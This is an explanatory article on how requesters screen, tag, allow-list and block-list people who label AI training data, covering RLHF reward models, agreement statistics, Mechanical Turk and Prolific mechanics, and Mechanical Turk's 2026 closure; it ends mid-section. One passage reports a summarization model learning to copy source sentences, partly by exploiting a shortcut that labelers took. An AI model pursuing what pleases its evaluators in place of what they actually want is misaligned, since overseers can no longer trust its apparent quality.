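# Choosing and excluding the people who label AI training data: worker qualifications, allow lists, block lists and separated roles

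## Why does it matter who labels the data?

Data labeling means attaching human judgments to examples so that developers can use them to train or test a machine-learning model. A person might mark which photographs contain a dog, or flag abusive comments. For chatbots and other systems that run on large language models, much of the work is comparing two answers to the same question and picking the better one. The person or organization that posts the work is the requester, the person paid to do it is the worker, and a single unit of it, such as one comparison, is a task.

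Requesters rarely accept every worker. They set entrance tests, attach tags to workers' records, keep lists of people who may or may not take a task, and sometimes bar a person who wrote an item from also judging it. Much of the research on these methods comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online small-task marketplace that closed in September 2026, but anyone who buys thousands of human judgments has to decide who may provide them.

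### One label, from the screen to the model

In one real comparison, a worker had to choose the more helpful of two answers to a request for interesting flavorings to mix into beef patties. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The worker chose the other, a ramble about mayonnaise that included the claim that people use it as a weapon.

For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, a marketplace for research participants. They admitted only native English speakers whose past work had an approval rating of at least 95%, and paid each $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The researchers blurred the text so that workers had to uncover it with the mouse, which recorded what they read. These screened workers skipped more words toward the end of an answer, skipped more of the answer they rejected, and often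 made up their minds before they had finished.

The worker's choice is a preference label. Developers collect many thousands of these and train a reward model on them, a model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, high for answers that workers would probably prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. For each pair of answers, training tries to make this quantity small:

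$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The two r's are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability that a worker picks the first. Suppose the reward model currently scores the teriyaki answer at 1.5 and the mayonnaise answer, which the worker chose, at 0.5. It then gives the worker's choice a probability of σ(−1), about 27%, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the mayonnaise score and lowers the teriyaki score. Had the worker chosen teriyaki, the loss would have been 0.31 and the adjustment a little over a third as large. A label that contradicts what the reward model has learned therefore changes the scores more than one that confirms it, even if the label is a mistake.

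One worker's judgment can also count many times. Ouyang and colleagues asked workers to rank between four and nine answers to a prompt, then split each ranking into pairs, so one worker's ranking of nine answers produced 36 pairs.

Workers are mostly not involved in the last step. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model toward higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), reward models were trained on at most 60,000 human labels and then used for about two million rounds of writing and scoring, more than thirty for every label.

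A model trained on workers' labels can pick up the workers' habits. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model this way to summarize text, and with 60,000 labels it copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Workers still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones, 96% of the time for the Reddit posts. The instructions told workers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so the model copied partly because that was the safest way to be accurate. But the researchers also suspected that workers took a shortcut, which the team failed to catch. Checking that a summary is a copy takes very little time, so a worker who looks mainly for copying can work fast.

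Developers also use the same kind of label to judge the finished model. InstructGPT was evaluated mainly by how often workers preferred its answers, and they preferred the largest version to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels trained it, since a good result shows little more than that the model pleases those people. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by hiring a second group who had produced no training data. That group's preferences were similar, although it came from the same vendors.

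Human labels carry less of the load today, because developers also train on feedback from other models and on problems with checkable solutions. They still matter a good deal in safety training, personalization and evaluation, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure just described.)

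### Three chances to control quality

*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (Ramírez and colleagues, 2021) divides quality control roughly into what a requester does before, during and after the work. Before the work, the requester selects and trains people. The selection criteria listed in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) include profiles, skills, reputation and trial tasks. During the work, the requester can mix in gold items, which have a known answer but look like all the other tasks. Afterwards, the requester can discard labels, or collect several per item and take the majority. These stages can overlap. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) describes a platform routine in which workers must pass a quiz to get in and then face hidden control questions. Workers who fail those questions typically have all their answers so far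 discarded.

In Ziegler and colleagues' project, Scale AI, the company that supplied the workers, taught the task to a small trusted group and used items on which that group agreed as hidden tests for freelancers. Scale removed freelancers who did badly and discarded their data. But labels went straight into training, so the reward model might already have learned from some of a poor worker's labels before anyone identified that worker. Screening was also expensive, because for a short training run, finding good workers could easily take more labels than the researchers kept. Both problems are reasons to select workers carefully at the start and to keep the good ones.

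Little is known about how AI companies now choose and screen labelers. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six model families from five companies. The reports from 2022 and 2023 contain some detail on hiring and screening. Later ones contain very little, and the documentation for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen contains none.

### Most comparisons have no answer key

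If a worker says that a photograph of a dog contains no dog, anyone can see the mistake. The mayonnaise choice also looks like a mistake, but there is no answer key to check it against, and the worker may have liked the offer of more recipes at the end of the rambling answer.

Ziegler and colleagues ran into this in 2019, and their figures are still a useful piece of history. Two authors of the paper, people who knew exactly what they were after and were trying to be consistent, picked the same best answer out of four only about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 25%. Between authors and hired workers, agreement was somewhere between 38% and 46%. (The paper's main text gives 38% for judging sentiment and 46% for summaries. An appendix table assigns those two numbers to pairs of workers, and has authors and workers agreeing 44% and 38% of the time. Both pairs of figures lie within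 that range.)

Bad workers are hard to find when agreement is this low. On ten test items, someone clicking at random would match an author two or three times, and an honest worker about four times. On a yes-or-no image task that careful people get right 95% of the time, the random clicker would get about five out of ten and the careful worker nine or ten. A requester can restrict the test to clear cases, as Scale did with its trusted group, but then the test measures how closely a worker agrees with that group on easy items. The requester learns little about how the worker handles close calls, which made up much of the training data.

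### Measuring agreement

Without a key, requesters mostly compare workers with one another. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two workers give the same label. Its weakness is that people agree by luck. Suppose two workers judge the same 100 pairs of answers:

| | Worker 2 picks the first answer | Worker 2 picks the second answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 picks the first answer | 50 | 10 | 60 |
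| Worker 1 picks the second answer | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, so raw agreement is 0.70. Cohen's kappa corrects this for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each worker picked each answer at the same overall rate but without regard to the item. Worker 1 picks the first answer 60% of the time and worker 2 picks it 70% of the time, so by chance both would pick it on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs. Both would pick the second on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12%. That makes P_e 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

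Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, matters most when one label is rare. If two workers each flag 5 of the same 100 answers as harmful and never flag the same one, their raw agreement is 90%, but their kappa is slightly below zero.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. It takes the amount of disagreement in the actual labels (D_o), divides it by the amount that would turn up if everyone's labels were pooled and paired at random (D_e), and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 1 − D_o/D_e. It can handle any number of workers, missing labels, and rating scales on which 4 against 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than 1 against 5. For the table above, alpha is 0.34, which is close to kappa, although the two are different statistics.

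Researchers who code texts by hand commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Preference data fall far below both thresholds. De Langis and colleagues measured 0.25. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, both public datasets, using a variant that gives partial credit for near misses.

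Raw agreement percentages from different tasks can also mislead. InstructGPT's training workers agreed with each other 73% of the time when choosing between two answers, while Ziegler et al. agreed with each other 60% of the time when choosing among four. Corrected for even guessing across the options (and ignoring ties), the two figures are similar, at about 0.45 and 0.47.

None of these agreement statistics measures correctness, meaning how well the labels match some trusted standard. James (2026) points out in *Counting on Consensus* that high agreement shows people apply a scheme consistently, but the scheme may still measure the wrong thing. For example, two workers who always pick the longer answer agree perfectly. In the InstructGPT paper, the training workers had passed a screening test and a second group had not, yet the unscreened group agreed more, 77% against 73%. The screening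 looked for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, among other things, so it may have selected for something other than agreement.

### Which bad labels can selection prevent?

A bad label can come from carelessness, misunderstanding the task, lack of skill or deceit. Honest disagreement looks the same in the data, because the labels don't match, but nobody has made an error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for mismatches caused by error and "signal" for disagreement that arises because a task draws on people's beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also attributes disagreement to ambiguous text and badly designed tasks, which the worker doesn't control.

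Selecting labelers should help most with errors caused by a lack of skill. Labelers tend to prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends expert labels and fact-checking as remedies. A test can establish in advance whether someone can spot a false step in a proof, and the result will probably still hold a week later. Attention is less stable. A worker can be alert for the test and tired by the two-hundredth comparison, so catching carelessness also requires checks during the work.

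When workers misunderstand a task, the requester is often at fault. Ramírez and colleagues point out that poorly written instructions misdirect workers. Rewriting the instructions costs less than failing more applicants, which may leave the requester with only the few people who happened to guess what was meant.

An entrance test can miss deceitful workers, because they can take it honestly and start cheating afterwards. The design of the task can make cheating easier. An early version of Ziegler and colleagues' task asked for ratings from 1 to 10, and they found that workers could use simple strategies to get past the filter if most scores were around 7 and 8.

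Labelers often disagree in good faith. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They judged that vague prompts or matters of taste, such as length and format, had influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Choosing labelers more selectively can reduce this kind of disagreement only by removing people whose tastes differ, which changes whose preferences the model learns.

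Some labels have no preference behind them. Ghafouri and colleagues found a worker who had rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This is hard to call carelessness, because the exchange gave the worker so little to have a view about. Workers' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency, so a requester cannot screen for inconsistency with a questionnaire. A requester can measure consistency once the labels are in, but filtering by it can change the overall ratings. In a dataset of harm ratings, the steadier half of the workers rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale than the other half, and dropping the highly inconsistent workers flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether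 a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be any better.

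## How does a tag on a worker's record open or close a task?

A requester who learns something about a worker, such as a test score or a habit of careless labeling, needs a way to act on it when posting the next task. On Mechanical Turk, the requester used a qualification, which was a tag on the worker's record, sometimes with a number. The platform checked the tag before it opened a task to that worker. Other platforms have similar tags under other names, so Mechanical Turk is still a useful example.

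### Tags and requirements on Mechanical Turk

By default, any active worker could take any task. Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers* explains how a requester could restrict a task to certain workers in three steps.

First, the requester created a qualification type, which defined the tag. It had a name and a description, and Amazon's *CreateQualificationType* shows that it could also include a test, an answer key, a time limit and a waiting period before a second attempt. Amazon also supplied some types of its own and kept them up to date. These recorded the number and percentage of a worker's tasks that requesters had approved, where the worker lived, whether they agreed to see adult material, and whether they held Amazon's Masters badge for good performance.

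Second, the requester gave the tag to workers, who didn't have to ask for it. According to Amazon's *AssociateQualificationWithWorker*, the requester supplied a worker's ID and a number (1 by default), and could give out only tags they had created. Requesters learned a worker's ID when that worker submitted work or applied for a qualification, so a list usually began with people the requester had already dealt with. Workers could also apply for a tag, which the requester could grant by hand or let the platform grant automatically, with or without a test. According to Amazon's *Managing qualification types*, tests required some programming because the requester web interface did not support them.

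Third, the requester attached a requirement to the task. A requirement named the tag, the comparison to make (the "comparator"), a value if the comparison needed one, and the action to guard. These were the comparators:

| Comparator | Who met the requirement |
|---|---|
| Exists | Anyone with the tag, whatever its number |
| DoesNotExist | Anyone without the tag |
| LessThan, LessThanOrEqualTo, GreaterThan, GreaterThanOrEqualTo | Anyone whose tag had a number on the right side of a threshold |
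| EqualTo, NotEqualTo | Anyone whose tag had, or had something other than, a given number or location |
| In, NotIn | Anyone whose tag had a number or location on, or off, a short list |

Amazon's tutorial *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* shows how scores controlled access to tasks. A requester posts tasks with known answers, and one worker gets 93% of them right. The requester stores 93 on that worker's record and opens a later task to anyone with a score of 80 or more. Because the record holds the score and not just a pass, the requester can later raise the minimum to 90 without testing everyone again.

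The guarded action setting determined how much of a task an unqualified worker could see. By default, such workers couldn't accept the task, but they could find it, preview it and apply for the missing tag. A stricter setting also blocked the preview, and the strictest removed the task from their search results. Amazon's *QualificationRequirement* explains that one task could mix these settings, so a worker might see it in the listings but be unable to open it.

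Amazon allowed up to ten requirements on a task, and a worker had to meet all of them. Requesters couldn't put an "or" between two requirements, so if a requester set one requirement for workers in the US and another for workers in Canada, nobody qualified. The requester could instead set a single requirement that used In and listed both countries, because location was one tag with many possible values. A requester who would accept either a medical test or a nursing certificate, and had stored them as two tags, had to create a third tag for people who held at least one.

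### The same tag can admit or exclude

An allow list on Mechanical Turk was a tag plus the comparator Exists. A block list was a tag plus DoesNotExist.

Amazon's *Creating a qualification type to exclude workers from selected tasks* shows how to build a block list of workers who have done badly. The requester creates a qualification type named "Excluded", assigns it to each of those workers, and adds a requirement to the task that "Excluded" must not be on a worker's record (DoesNotExist). At its strictest setting, the requirement hides the task from them. Changing only DoesNotExist to Exists would open the task to the excluded workers and no one else.

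A new worker has none of the requester's tags, so an allow list shuts that person out and a block list lets them in. A block list can't keep out a careless worker until the requester has received some bad work from them. If the requester uses an allow list instead, they pay for testing up front and turn away good workers who haven't taken the test.

This kind of exclusion was milder than an account block, which could count against the worker's whole account, but workers could find out about it. They could see their qualifications, and Amazon emailed them about a new one unless the requester turned the message off. The tutorial's sample code doesn't turn it off, so if a requester copied it exactly, the task would have been hidden from the worker, but Amazon would have emailed them about a new qualification called "Excluded".

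### A worked example

Suppose a requester collecting preference labels gives a "Passed" tag to workers who do well on a test and an "Excluded" tag to workers whose later labels look careless. The practice task requires only that a worker not have the "Excluded" tag. The main task also requires the "Passed" tag. On both tasks, the "Excluded" requirement has the strictest guard, while the "Passed" requirement on the main task has the default one.

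Ana has passed the test. Ben passed it too, but then clicked the first answer every time for a week and received the second tag. Chloe is new.

| Worker | Tags | Practice task | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Passed | Can accept | Can accept |
| Ben | Passed, Excluded | Can't see it | Can't see it |
| Chloe | None | Can accept | Can preview it, but not accept |

Ben is on both lists, so the main task is closed to him. A worker has to meet every requirement, and Ben meets only one of the task's two, so no special rule has to give the block list priority. If A is the set of workers on the allow list and B the set on the block list, the task is open to A \ B, the members of A who are not in B. The order in which Ben received the tags doesn't matter. Even with another good test result, he would stay excluded until the requester removed the "Excluded" tag.

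The only requirement Chloe doesn't meet is "Passed", which stops her from accepting the main task but not from previewing it. The requester probably wants this, since Chloe can look at the work and decide whether the test is worth taking.

A requester can easily choose the wrong comparator, for example by writing the block list as "Excluded NotEqualTo 1" because the tag's default value is 1. Amazon describes NotEqualTo as admitting workers who have the tag with a different value. Ana and Chloe fail this requirement because they don't have the tag, and Ben fails because his value is 1, so nobody can do the work.

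Delays in assigning tags could also cause trouble. *Workers who were Granted a Qualification for my Study*, by CloudResearch, a company that sold tools for running studies on Mechanical Turk, explains why workers complained that they couldn't take studies they had been promised. Most often, they had tried in the first few minutes after launch, before the platform had assigned the tags. On a block list, the same delay would presumably have let in some people who should have been excluded. Other workers who complained had the right tag but failed another requirement, such as a demographic one.

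### Mephisto's records and checks

Research teams could let software handle these steps. *Mephisto* (Urbanek and Ringshia, 2023) describes an open-source framework for running labeling projects, which the two built at Meta partly because outsiders could rarely rerun anyone's data collection. They examined 35 of the most cited machine-learning datasets and found that 31 came with some description of how people had collected the labels, but only three included the code for collection and quality control. If the selection rules are part of published code, another team can at least apply the same ones.

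Mephisto divides a project into several kinds of record. A task is the whole job, such as labeling 50,000 images. A task run is one launch of it, such as a pilot on the first 1,000. Each run consists of assignments, such as a set of five images, and each assignment has one or more units, each representing one person's contribution. To measure agreement on those five images, a researcher creates two units and has two people label the images separately. A worker record holds everything a person has done for the researcher, and an agent is one worker paired with one unit.

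Mephisto distinguishes a worker from an agent, which is one worker on one unit of work. When a researcher rejects a bad piece of work, the decision applies to the agent, whereas a tag belongs to the worker and so carries over to the next run and to other tasks. Tags are free-form, so researchers can create one for any reason. Urbanek and Ringshia mention using them for allow lists, block lists, records of skills, and projects in which taking one role disqualifies a person from another.

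The framework also has three ready-made checks that can supply the evidence for a tag:

- Onboarding is a separate stage for people who haven't done the task before, in which they learn what it requires.
- Screening makes a worker's first real unit a chosen one, usually easy to verify, so that software can check the result before the worker gets more.
- Gold units are Mephisto's version of gold items, and turn up periodically during the work.

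Researchers still have to decide what counts as a pass, and Urbanek and Ringshia expect that to take a few rounds of piloting.

In their tutorial for ParlAI, a toolkit for dialogue research that uses Mephisto, Urbanek, Dinan and colleagues suggest a short entrance test for tasks where it takes less than five minutes to tell whether someone can do the work. Workers see the test once, and the software gives those who fail a tag called a "block qualification", which closes the task to them. They call this soft-blocking and recommend it for people who are trying hard but not quite getting it, because those workers can still do the researcher's other tasks. But all tasks that use the same block-qualification name share one block list, so a researcher who never changes the name will shut a worker out of every task for failing one test.

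The same tutorial describes a cap on the number of units each worker can do, which applies regardless of the quality of their work. At a cap of one, each assignment goes to a different person, so no single worker's habits can dominate the data.

### Lists and skill pools on Prolific

On Prolific, the marketplace where de Langis and colleagues recruited, requesters choose filters from a menu, such as first language or an age range, instead of setting comparators. They can also add lists of particular people.

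Prolific has two kinds of list, which behave differently once a study is live. A participant group is a reusable list of IDs that the requester maintains. Prolific's *How to create and manage participant groups* explains that changes to a group take effect at once, so people the requester adds can see the study and people the requester removes no longer can. Anyone who has already started may still finish, and the requester has to pay them. A custom allow list is typed into a single study. Prolific's *How can I invite specific participants to my study?* warns that requesters can add people to this list after publication but can't remove anyone. A requester who expects to drop workers partway through should use a group. The page also advises against combining an allow list with other filters, because people on the list have to pass those filters too and some may not, which is what kept Ben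 out of the main task.

Requesters can also build lists from earlier studies. The filter that includes past participants accepts only those whose work the requester approved, while the one that excludes them covers everyone who took part, including people who gave up or ran out of time. Prolific's *How can I prevent specific participants from accessing my study?* says the exclusion covers only people who completed the earlier study before the new one was published. If two studies run at the same time, the same person may be able to do both.

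A list that updates itself would close most of that gap. People who finish a study on Prolific return to the site with a completion code, and Prolific's *Finding the right participants* describes how that code can trigger an action. The requester creates a group, sets the study to block it, and assigns a code to people who fail a check. Anyone who returns with that code joins the group and can't enter the study again. The group works like the "Excluded" tag, but nobody has to add people by hand. Since groups are reusable, the requester could presumably block the same group from a second study.

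For traits that no filter covers, requesters can ask their own screening questions at the start of a study. Prolific requires them to pay everyone they screen out at least £0.10 or $0.14, and to set a maximum number of people who can be screened out. The study pauses when it reaches that number, so badly chosen criteria soon halt recruitment.

Prolific also tests people itself and sells access to those who pass. Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks* lists several pools of these people. To join the comparative reasoning pool, which Prolific recommends for preference labeling, candidates read AI-generated answers, choose the better one and justify the choice against a set of criteria. Candidates for the fact-checking pool find errors in a text and supply references, and those for the writing pool write instructions for a task such as preparing a drink.

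People qualify for the image, video and audio pools through experience with such tasks on Prolific instead. Two filters that look alike on the menu may therefore represent different things, one an exam and the other a work history. The description of the pools gives no pass marks. A requester doesn't have to write a test, but accepts Prolific's judgment of which answer is better, which may not match the requester's own guidelines.

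### When someone else manages the workers

A company that labels data with its own staff has little need for comparators. In SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labeling service for machine-learning developers, a customer can set up a private workforce of employees or outside experts and divide it into teams. Each labeling job goes to one team. Amazon's *Private workforce* gives the example of medical images, which should go to people who know about them. The team is in effect an allow list. One person can belong to several teams, so a radiologist could label both X-rays and general photographs.

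WorkFusion, which sells companies automation software that can send tasks to people, also has qualifications much like those on Mechanical Turk. Its *Create and assign Qualifications to workers* describes tags that workers can request, with or without a test, and refers readers to Amazon's guide for writing the tests. On Mechanical Turk, workers had to meet every requirement, but according to WorkFusion's *Qualification*, a worker with any one tag from a set can preview the task unless the requester ticks a box to require them all. Someone who moved a set of Mechanical Turk requirements to WorkFusion and missed that box would show the task to more people than before. WorkFusion can also hold the number of qualified workers constant, which Amazon's requirements could not do.

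Ground Truth customers can instead hire an outside vendor, which then chooses the workers, as Scale AI did for Ziegler and colleagues. The customer can specify what kind of worker it wants, but the vendor keeps the records that would show whether the workers fit that description.

### What requesters lost when Mechanical Turk closed

News that Amazon would close Mechanical Turk came out on August 25, 2026, and the marketplace shut on September 30. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) reported that Amazon gave no reason beyond an "assessment" of its services, and that some insurance and travel companies were rushing to find alternatives. Lee (2026), in *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, told researchers at the University of Nebraska to review and update their approved study protocols.

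The closure affected even developers who had never posted a task on Mechanical Turk directly. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) state that Mechanical Turk workers are also no longer available in SageMaker Ground Truth or in Amazon Augmented AI, a service for human review of model outputs. Amazon has closed Ground Truth to new customers, but existing customers can still use it with private teams or vendors.

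Requesters could keep copies of their lists, but a tag on Mechanical Turk belonged to a worker ID, which Iowa State University's *MTurk guidance* describes as a 14-character code. Amazon knew the name and address behind the code, but requesters did not. Amazon's *Acceptable Use Policy* also prohibited them from asking for an email address or phone number, or from having the work done somewhere else. These rules protected workers' privacy, but they left requesters who followed them with no way to find those workers again. Mephisto users have the same problem. In 2023 the framework's only connection to a real crowd was to Mechanical Turk, so any tags from that time that are still in a team's database belong to people the team can't contact.

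CloudResearch's *Connect* says, "No platform can port MTurk worker identities." CloudResearch sells a replacement and benefits when requesters start afresh, but it is clearly right on this point. A requester can reuse the test, answer key, pass mark and instructions. The old labels are also usable, and their IDs still show which ones came from the same person. But a new allow list has to start with new people taking the test.

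A block list is harder to replace. If Ben moves to another platform and gets a new ID, the requester sees a newcomer with no tags, like Chloe. A new test might not screen Ben out, since Ben passed the last one. Lists of people who have already seen the test questions or taken part in an earlier round of a study are hard to replace for the same reason. The requester can't recognize these people, and they may not remember or mention it.

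Workers lost their records too. A person with thousands of approved tasks and tags from a dozen requesters had built up something like a résumé, but it doesn't count on any other platform. Kauffman, who wrote *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), is a former worker and organizer for whom the site had been a full-time job. Workers had about a month's notice, and most of those Kauffman encountered heard the news from other workers.

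Tags can be designed to move with workers. HUMAN Protocol, a blockchain-based system for distributing online work, lets workers publish a qualification on a blockchain, signed by the service that issued it. HUMAN Protocol's *Qualifications System* explains that the record includes the worker's blockchain address, so other parties can check that it is genuine. This could make an allow list portable if the next requester trusts the original test. It would do little for block lists, because workers choose whether to publish a tag and have no reason to publish one labeled "Excluded".

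## Do a worker's past record and platform badges predict good work?

Mechanical Turk had three filters that a requester could use without writing a test: a minimum approval rate, a minimum number of approved tasks, and Amazon's Masters badge. Prolific still offers versions of the first two, letting requesters filter by approval rate and number of completed studies. Its example is a filter for people with at least 50 completed studies and a 100% approval rate.

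### What goes into an approval rate

An approval rate is the share of a worker's submissions that requesters have accepted. CloudResearch's *Participant Approval Ratings* gives the example of someone who has completed 500 projects and had 5 rejected, for a rate of 99%. Mechanical Turk calculated the rate in the same way, except that it gave any worker with fewer than 100 submitted assignments a rate of 100%, regardless of rejections. Amazon explained that a single rejection can change a short record by many points, which is statistically meaningless. For example, one rejection in ten would give a rate of 90%. But a new worker with 30 rejections out of 40 also had a rate of 100%, and would have qualified for work that required only a 99% approval rate.

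Requesters could close this gap by also requiring more than 100 approved tasks. But that count measured only volume, so a worker who had tagged 5,000 photographs looked the same as one who had written 5,000 summaries.

### Requesters approve almost everything

Requesters rarely reject a submission, which means refusing to pay for it. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers who used CloudResearch's tools rejected 0.5% of 40 million submissions, and that 49% of these researchers had never rejected one. Yet studies of survey data most often find that 8% to 12% of responses are poor. Many ethics boards forbid researchers to withhold payment, checking work takes time, and a rejection may punish someone who tried.

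If 10% of submissions are poor and every rejection falls on one of them, requesters reject one poor submission in twenty. A worker who submits only poor work would then still have an approval rate of about 95%, which is the minimum researchers most often set.

*Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) describes a study open to every worker on Mechanical Turk, where 246 of the 250 who took part had an approval rate of at least 95% anyway. Among workers recruited with fewer than 50 approved tasks, 79% passed all four attention checks, compared with 81% of a sample that met the usual minimums. The usual minimum of 100 approved tasks excluded about 35% of all workers, apparently for very little gain.

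Most of the people who got through at that time were attentive, but by 2024 most were not. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, gave a questionnaire to 305 workers recruited with no filter, 296 with an approval rate of at least 95%, and 59 Masters. They hid five trivial check questions in it, including whether a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20% of the workers in each of the first two groups got all five right. Each real question also appeared twice in different words. The average correlation between a worker's two sets of answers was 0.11 without a filter, and the 95% minimum did not improve it significantly. A second round with new workers and another questionnaire gave similar results.

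On Prolific, researchers rejected 0.5% of submissions in 2025, the same share as in the CloudResearch figures. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* attributes this to screening that removes problem participants before they reach a study. That may be partly true, since Prolific invites only 13% of its waitlist and little more than half of those invited pass its entry checks. But researchers on Mechanical Turk rejected work just as rarely while their data were getting worse, so a low rejection rate is poor evidence of good work. Prolific's rules also keep the rate down. According to *How do I reject or return a submission?*, each study has a default limit on rejections, and the site approves submissions automatically after 21 days.

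Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, checked how well Prolific approvals track one kind of bad work, AI-assisted submissions. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to 712,930 submissions and found AI help in 1% of them. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the rest. They also approved all 60 assisted submissions that reached a payment decision in studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. Filtering by approval rate would have excluded hardly any of the workers who used AI.

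### Kummerfeld's test of fifteen combinations

A stricter minimum might still be useful. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, combined three bands of approval rate (97–98%, 98–99% and 99–100%) with five bands of approved-task count, and recruited about 15 US workers for each of the 15 combinations. The workers did one of two tasks:

- **Coreference.** Workers read a 244-word document and marked every mention of two particular people or things. Kummerfeld scored them with the F-score, which falls when a worker misses mentions or marks wrong ones, and counted 80% or more as good.
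- **Sentiment.** Workers rated how positive or negative ten short texts were. Kummerfeld counted an average error below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 as good. Two students from Kummerfeld's lab had errors of 0.11 and 0.09.

Workers with approval rates below 99% did poorly on both tasks. On coreference, fewer than a quarter in any of these groups did well. Within the top approval band, coreference scores rose with the number of approved tasks, while sentiment scores were lowest in the middle groups and highest in the most experienced group. Kummerfeld concluded that requesters could lower the minimum to 2,500 approved tasks without much effect on quality, and that the effect of going lower depends on the task.

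The finding about approval rates is better supported, because the coreference groups below 99% include 141 workers in total. The 2,500 figure depends on comparing groups of about 15, where one person changes the result by almost seven percentage points. If 10 out of 15 do well, the true share could plausibly be from 38% to 88%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of quality. In a follow-up, Kummerfeld opened the coreference task to anyone with a 99% rate and at least 1,000 approved tasks, and 60 of 92 workers (65%) did well.

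Some of the experienced workers' advantage may have come from knowing when to abandon a task. In all, 657 people opened the coreference task and then gave it up, and more of them came from the groups that scored well.

These results are consistent with the failure of the 95% minimum, because nearly everyone cleared 95% and any information in the approval rate was in the top one or two percentage points. But few people met a strict minimum. Hauser and colleagues found fewer than 3,500 workers on all of Mechanical Turk with a 99% rate and 1,000 approved tasks.

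A strict minimum approval rate also stopped working on Mechanical Turk. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They required a US location and an approval rate above 98%. They flagged 84% of the Mechanical Turk participants as likely users of a language model, compared with 8% on Prolific. The flags were based mainly on copying and pasting, so they are not proof. Because Amazon recorded approval rates as whole numbers, these Mechanical Turk workers had rates of 99% or 100%, the range where Kummerfeld had found the best work. Some may have been new accounts, which automatically have a 100% rate, since Xu and Malkin set no minimum number of tasks.

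Strict filters have coincided with good data on Prolific. In *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025), researchers recruited US workers with a 98% approval rate and at least 500 submissions to rate video quality, and repeated each test with five separate groups. The ratings were about as reproducible as those from Mechanical Turk workers the team had already vetted. The study did not test unfiltered Prolific workers, so the good results may be due to Prolific's entry checks rather than the filters.

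### Was the Masters badge any better?

Amazon gave the Masters badge to workers its statistical monitoring identified as high performers, and could revoke it. It never published the criteria. Requesters paid an extra 5% of the worker's reward to use Masters, and CloudResearch's *Selecting Worker Requirements* says there is no evidence that they are worth the fee for basic surveys.

Shimoni and Axelrod's results contradict that advice, at least for 2024. At least 90% of the Masters answered all five check questions correctly, and their two sets of answers correlated at about 0.7. A separate group of 24 Masters reported an average approval rate of 99.67%, so these badge holders were at the very top of the range. However, the task was a questionnaire about mobile phones, which requires only attention and honesty.

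Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, tested Masters on work that also required some skill, labeling farm-camera images of cattle. In the easy task, workers said whether a balloon-like object, a membrane that appears during birth, was visible near a cow's rear. In the hard task, they judged whether one cow was mounting another and, if not, chose one of four labels for how many cows were in the picture and how much of them was hidden.

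Each task had its own entrance test. Workers needed 8 out of 10 images right on the easy one and 5 out of 7 on the hard one. The researchers then tried each test as the filter for both tasks, and compared the results with those of Masters and of unfiltered workers. Three workers labeled each image, and the researchers combined their answers by a vote that gave more weight to workers who seemed more accurate. This table gives the accuracy of the combined labels, with the number of workers in brackets:

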